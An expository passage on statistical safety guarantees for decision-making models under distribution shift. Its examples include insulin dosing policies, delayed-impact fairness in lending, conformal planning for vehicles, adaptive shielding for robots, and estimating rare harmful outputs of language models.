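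These calculations assume that the lender knows who would repay. If it refuses everyone the model flags, it never finds out which of them were false positives, even if it records their sex. To find out, it would have to approve some flagged applicants at random and see whether they repay.

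## How are dangerous events handled when the model's own actions cause them?

Insulin records show what happened after the dose a patient took, but not what would have happened after a different dose. When Z results from the model's decision, replacing the model changes the distribution of Z, even if the patients, their meals and the doses a specialist would order stay the same.

Researchers describe a model that makes decisions as a policy, π(a | x), which is the probability of taking action a in context x. For the insulin calculator, the context might be the meal and the patient's current blood sugar, and the action is the dose. With Z as the indicator of a dangerous low, the specification is

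g(π) = Σₓ P(x) · Σₐ π(a | x) · P(Z = 1 | x, a) − τ

Each term multiplies how often a context occurs, how often the policy takes an action in it, and how often harm follows that action. A new policy changes only the middle factor. If π₀ is the old policy, the other two factors cancel from the importance weight:

[P(x) · π(a | x) · P(z | x, a)] / [P(x) · π₀(a | x) · P(z | x, a)] = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

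This is covariate shift with the pair (X, A) as the input and Z as the label. Developers usually have to estimate importance weights, but here they can calculate them exactly if they know both policies.

Suppose a clinic has records of 10,000 meals, and its old policy chose at random between a standard and a high dose. A new policy would give the high dose more often.

| Meal and dose | Meals | Lows | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Weighted lows |
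|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meal, standard dose | 4,000 | 8 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 6 |
| Small meal, high dose | 1,000 | 40 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 80 |
| Large meal, standard dose | 2,500 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Large meal, high dose | 2,500 | 25 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 45 |
| All | 10,000 | 78 | | | | 132 |

With a tolerance of 1%, the old policy is safe because lows followed 0.78% of meals, but the new one is unsafe, at 1.32%. Running the new policy on the old records and averaging Z would still give 0.78%, as it would for any policy, because every recorded low followed a dose that the old policy chose.

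### When the weights are valid

Overlap here means that the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. If the old policy gave the high dose for only 1 in 1,000 small meals and the new policy would give it for half of them, each record of a high dose for a small meal would have a weight of 500.

The records must also include everything that influenced both the old decisions and the outcome. Suppose nurses chose the standard dose whenever a patient planned to exercise, but nobody recorded this. The high dose would look safer than it is, because the patients who received it were mostly inactive. A new policy that ignored exercise would give high doses to active patients too, so the weighted estimate of its risk would be too low.

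Harm can also depend on several decisions in a row. If a low at night depends on all three of the day's doses, the weight for that day is the product of three ratios. Three ratios of 2 give a weight of 8, and ten give 1,024, so estimates become less reliable as the sequence gets longer.

The example has no conditioning event, because every meal gets a dose. If the specification covers only meals for which the model recommended insulin, developers can again use the same weights to average a quantity that equals Z − τ for those meals and 0 for the others.

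### Early experiments with insulin and delayed impact

Thomas and colleagues' 2019 insulin experiment applied these ideas to a bolus calculator with two adjustable settings:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate and a CR of 10, the first term is 6 units. If blood sugar is 60 points above the target and CF is 30, the second term adds 2 units. The right settings differ between patients, and a CR set too low makes the doses too large.

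The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy from records of actions and their results. A Seldonian version changed the settings only if the new policy passed a safety test for low blood sugar. In the simulations, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm produced dangerous policies, and the Seldonian one avoided them. The experiment did not test a change in how patients respond to insulin.

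Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, brought the same approach to classification. They point out that a lending model can satisfy a standard fairness definition and still harm a disadvantaged group over time. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), uses records of what happened after an existing model's predictions, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the lending decision. Higher values are better, so the specification has the opposite sign:

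g(θ) = τ − E[impact | group]

ELF multiplies each recorded impact by the new model's probability of making the recorded prediction, divided by the old model's probability of making it. It then runs the ordinary held-out test on these weighted values. The guarantee assumes that the impact on a person with given features, label and group depends only on the prediction they received, not on which model made it. This assumption could fail if impacts depend on how many other people receive the same decision. For example, a loan to one shop owner may be worth less if the new model also lends to all the owner's competitors.

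In the experiment, a classifier predicted whether young people leaving foster care in the United States would get a full-time job. The features came from real records, but Weber and colleagues generated the impacts as a weighted average of the prediction and random noise, with a lower average for Black youths than for white youths. The prediction had a weight of 0.9 in the main experiment. ELF had to ensure that the new model's average impact on each race was at least as good as the old model's, with a failure probability of at most 10% for each.

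ELF returned no unfair model in 500 trials, which is good evidence that it met the 10% limit. The comparison methods, which included Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, enforced standard fairness definitions. All of them always violated the impact requirement for Black youths, and each violated the one for white youths always or often. These results show that standard fairness definitions do not ensure good long-term outcomes. They do not show how ELF compares with other ways to control impact, because none of the comparison methods used the impact data.

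ELF never returned a model with fewer than 1,000 records. Its models were 83% accurate at 1,000 records, while the other methods exceeded 90%. ELF returned a model in 91% of trials with 4,096 records, and its accuracy approached that of the other methods as the data grew. It returned a model less often when predictions had less influence on the impact, because their effect was harder to distinguish from noise.

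Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the world stays the same between data collection and deployment. This assumption is demanding when impact is delayed, because a bank that measures savings after two years is always working with records of decisions at least two years old.

### Limiting how far a new policy can move

A developer whose new policy fails the safety test may still be able to use part of it. Prinster and colleagues combine a safe policy π₀ with a new policy π, which someone has optimised for performance, by limiting how much more likely any action can become:

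π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x))

The combined policy is the same as the safe policy when β is small enough and the same as the new policy when β is large enough. For the clinic's small meals, setting β = 1 lowers the probability of the high dose from the new policy's 40% to the safe policy's 20% and leaves the standard dose at 60%. Rescaling these to add to 100% gives 25% for the high dose and 75% for the standard dose. Across all meals, the rate of lows is 1.32% with β = 2, 1.19% with β = 1.5, 1.01% with β = 1 and 0.97% with β = 0.9. If the clinic knew these true rates, it could use β = 0.9 to stay within a limit of 1%.

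In practice the clinic would have to choose β from a sample. The algorithm does this by conformal risk control, increasing β from a small value for as long as the weighted average loss in the safe policy's records stays within the limit α. The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β could change, in relative terms, if one record were different. The cap makes the policy change smoothly with β, so the proof does not assume that harm varies smoothly in the outside world.

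The extra term matters most when harms are rare. For a yes-or-no harm with α = 1% and ε = 0.02, the limit is 1% + 0.99 · 0.02, or almost 3%. The guarantee holds on average, not with high confidence. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds of improvement, so the researchers approximate them.

The method was tested in two settings where the algorithm chose its own next data. The first used three regression data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing sections and healthcare use. The algorithm tended to request the records whose predictions were most uncertain, which were also likely to violate an artificial constraint. The method kept the violation rate at the intended 20%, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than one trained without the limit.

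In the second setting, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In both settings, a violation wasted an evaluation but put no one at risk, so the limits were far looser than a clinic would accept.

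The method assumes that each context stays as common as before and that the same action in the same context still has the same consequences. Prinster and colleagues say that if the contexts begin to shift, developers may need to recalibrate or accept some loss of control.

### When the environment changes too

After deployment, the contexts and the consequences of actions can change along with the policy. The full importance weight then has three factors:

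Q(x, a, z) / P(x, a, z) = [Q(x) / P(x)] · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · [Q(z | x, a) / P(z | x, a)]

Developers know the second factor and can estimate the first from new contexts, but the third is harder to estimate. For example, the same braking in the same situation causes more collisions on an icy road, and old records do not show how many more. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle this, and each makes a different assumption about what stays the same.

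*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies **robust conformal planning** to a self-driving vehicle that predicts where the vehicles around it will go. The planner draws a region around each predicted position and looks for a route that avoids a collision as long as the other vehicles stay inside those regions. The method assumes that a measurable feature of the environment, such as traffic density, largely determines how other road users behave.

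Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions. To cover the true positions 90% of the time, it uses roughly the 90th percentile of past prediction errors. If drivers become less predictable, regions based on old errors are too small. The researchers therefore train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each traffic condition. In deployment, the vehicle observes the current condition, generates matching errors, and calculates the region's size from them.

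Since the generated errors will not match the real ones exactly, the method adds a margin that depends on r, the largest allowed distance between the two distributions. For example, if the 90th percentile of the generated errors is 0.6 metres and real errors are at most 0.2 metres larger, a region with a radius of 0.8 metres is enough. The probability of avoiding a collision for the whole journey is then at least 90%, as long as r is correct and the planner can always find a route. The vehicle cannot know r in advance, so the researchers estimate it from some data for the current condition or, failing that, for similar conditions.

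They simulated a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, in ten environments that differed progressively from the original. They trained the generative model on five and kept the other five for testing. Both versions with a margin met the 90% target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, regions based on the original data led to frequent collisions, and regions based on generated errors without a margin led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the regions were too small, so a low collision rate alone does not show that the regions are valid.

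Speed could be a problem outside the simulation. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, but the simulation moved forward in steps of an eighth of a second. A controller that needed the full half second would fall behind. Rahaman and colleagues also leave shifts caused by other road users reacting to the vehicle for future work. For example, pedestrians who learn that the vehicle always stops may step out more often, in which case its policy would have changed the distribution of their behaviour.

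**Adaptive shielding** assumes that the physics changes only in ways that a fixed set of functions can describe. A shield checks a policy's proposed actions and replaces those that look unsafe. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, study robots that cannot directly measure properties such as friction, gravity or their own mass. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

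predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a)

Here, s is the current state. As the robot moves, the shield recalculates the weights b₁ to bₖ from its latest movements, without retraining the functions. On a slippery floor, for example, the weights soon reflect that the robot slides further after each push.

When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. From the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, it subtracts an allowance for prediction error. It then picks one of the actions with the largest positive scores, or the highest-scoring action if none is positive. The theorem states that

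long-run rate of violations ≤ δ + e · (1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the allowance, and e reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ = 2%, the limit is 2% if it always finds one, but 6.9% if e is 5%. The theorem says only that e lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the limit is 100%. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing e = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

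The proof also assumes that the allowance covers the error for the action the robot takes. That may not hold, because choosing the action with the best predicted margin introduces the same selection bias as choosing among many tested models.

Kwon and colleagues trained two simulated robots on four tasks, with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested the robots with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. Six existing methods received the true parameter values, while the new method had to infer them. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages risky actions, consistently gave a good balance between task performance and violations. Two of the existing methods also had few violations but performed the tasks less well. The shield ran its full check on between 7% and 29% of steps, depending on the task, and in the slowest case it increased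 the time per episode from 4.7 to 6.5 seconds. Each method had only three training runs, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

**Bounds on context change** assume that danger rises gradually as conditions change. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) represents the current conditions as a point in a space of contexts and gives the bound

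probability of a violation ≤ α + L · d

The first term, α, is the probability under the old conditions, d is the distance that the context has moved, and L is how sensitive safety is to the context. If α is 4%, L is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the bound is 9%. The paper only sketches the proof. It also does not estimate L, so a developer could not use the bound to certify a particular policy. Some dangers also rise abruptly. For example, a wet road can turn from safe to treacherous within a degree or two as the temperature falls past freezing.

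Tomashevskiy's algorithm forecasts how much the context will change and compares this with the largest changes from which the system has recovered quickly in the past. If the forecast change is larger, the algorithm penalises risky actions during training and applies a stricter shield. Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car merging into traffic, with ten runs for each version.

| Rate of violations | No protection | Penalty only | Shield only | Both |
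|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps after a switch | 6.9% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | 7.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Worst 1,000 steps | 8.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The experiment could not isolate the period just after a change, when the paper says the combined method is meant to keep the system safe. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that further switches can fall within this window. The results show that the protections reduced violations in rapidly changing traffic, and that the shield alone did better than the combined method on two of the three measures.

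### A case in which covariate shift is enough

Ordinary covariate shift may be a reasonable assumption when the input already shows whether the situation is safe. *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) discusses robots that use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the camera will see next. A classifier then uses the predicted image to predict whether the robot is safe. The predicted images are often distorted, so they differ from the real ones on which the classifier was trained, but the paper assumes that the probability of safety given the image stays the same.

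Here Z is safety and X is the image, so weights of Q(X)/P(X) would correct the classifier's estimated error rate if P(Z | X) stays the same. This assumption is plausible because an image of a pole leaning at 50 degrees shows an unsafe pole, whatever produced the image. It would be much less plausible if Z were safety several seconds later, because that depends on what the controller does next. A new controller could then change P(Z | X) without changing the current image.

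Overlap can fail even here because world models sometimes produce images in which an object appears twice or disappears. Mao and colleagues therefore removed the classifier instead of reweighting. They used an existing image model to locate the objects and a large language model to predict where each would move. They could then calculate safety directly, for example by checking whether the pole was within 45 degrees of vertical.

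For a simulated lunar lander, the standard world model missed every unsafe case because it always predicted "safe". Its F1 score, a common measure of classifier performance, was still between 0.78 and 0.86. When GPT-3.5 received four past observations, the new method missed less than 1% of unsafe cases, though its F1 score fell to 0.45 at one of the longer prediction horizons. With the same four observations, it missed 89% of unsafe cases when predicting a falling pole 30 steps ahead, compared with almost 100% for the standard model. Removing the covariate shift in the images thus did not solve the separate problem of predicting how objects move.

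### Events too rare to observe

The experiments described above tolerated failure rates of 2% or more, but a developer might need to show that an event such as a diabetic coma follows fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. By the calculation that earlier gave 299 harmless records for a 1% tolerance, n independent trials without an event put a 95% upper limit on the true rate p:

p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an event. At three meals a day, that is 27 years of records for one patient, or a month of records for about 330 patients. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Meals eaten by the same patient are not fully independent, which raises the requirement further.

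These numbers apply to the policy that produced the records. For a new policy, the rate of harm is the weighted average of Z in the old records, so it cannot exceed the old rate multiplied by the largest weight:

new rate ≤ w_max · old rate

With a largest weight of 2, as in the clinic's example, the old rate has to be below 1 in 20,000, and showing this takes 60,000 records without an event. If harm depends on a day's three doses and each can have a weight of 2, the largest weight is 8, and the clinic needs records of 240,000 days without harm to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 days are harmful. This bound is cautious because it allows for all the harm coming from the actions with the largest weight, which records without any harm cannot rule out.

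**Low-probability estimation** tries to calculate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. One approach is to make the event more common in simulation, then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose a dangerous low occurs only when a patient both exercises hard and leaves half the meal, each of which happens independently at 1 in 100 meals. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would produce one low on average. If the developer instead simulates each circumstance half the time, about 2,500 of the 10,000 runs end in a low. The developer weights each low by (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004, so together they count as one low in 10,000 runs. The estimate is the same on average, but its typical error falls from about 100% of the true rate to about 2%.

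For a neural network, developers usually do not know which circumstances to make more common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two solutions on small language models with up to four layers. The first finds inputs that make the rare output more likely by using the model's gradients, which show how changes to the input affect the output. The second fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates the rare output's probability under that distribution. The outputs had probabilities between about 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once in ordinary sampling. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the gradient-based one did best.

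Jones and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it never did so in an ordinary test. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many queries.

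Both estimates apply to a particular distribution of inputs. If users start asking different questions after deployment, a harmful answer can become far more common even if the model doesn't change. When the harm occurs outside the model, as with insulin, the developer also needs a simulator of the patient. If illness can also cause low blood sugar but the simulator leaves it out, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.
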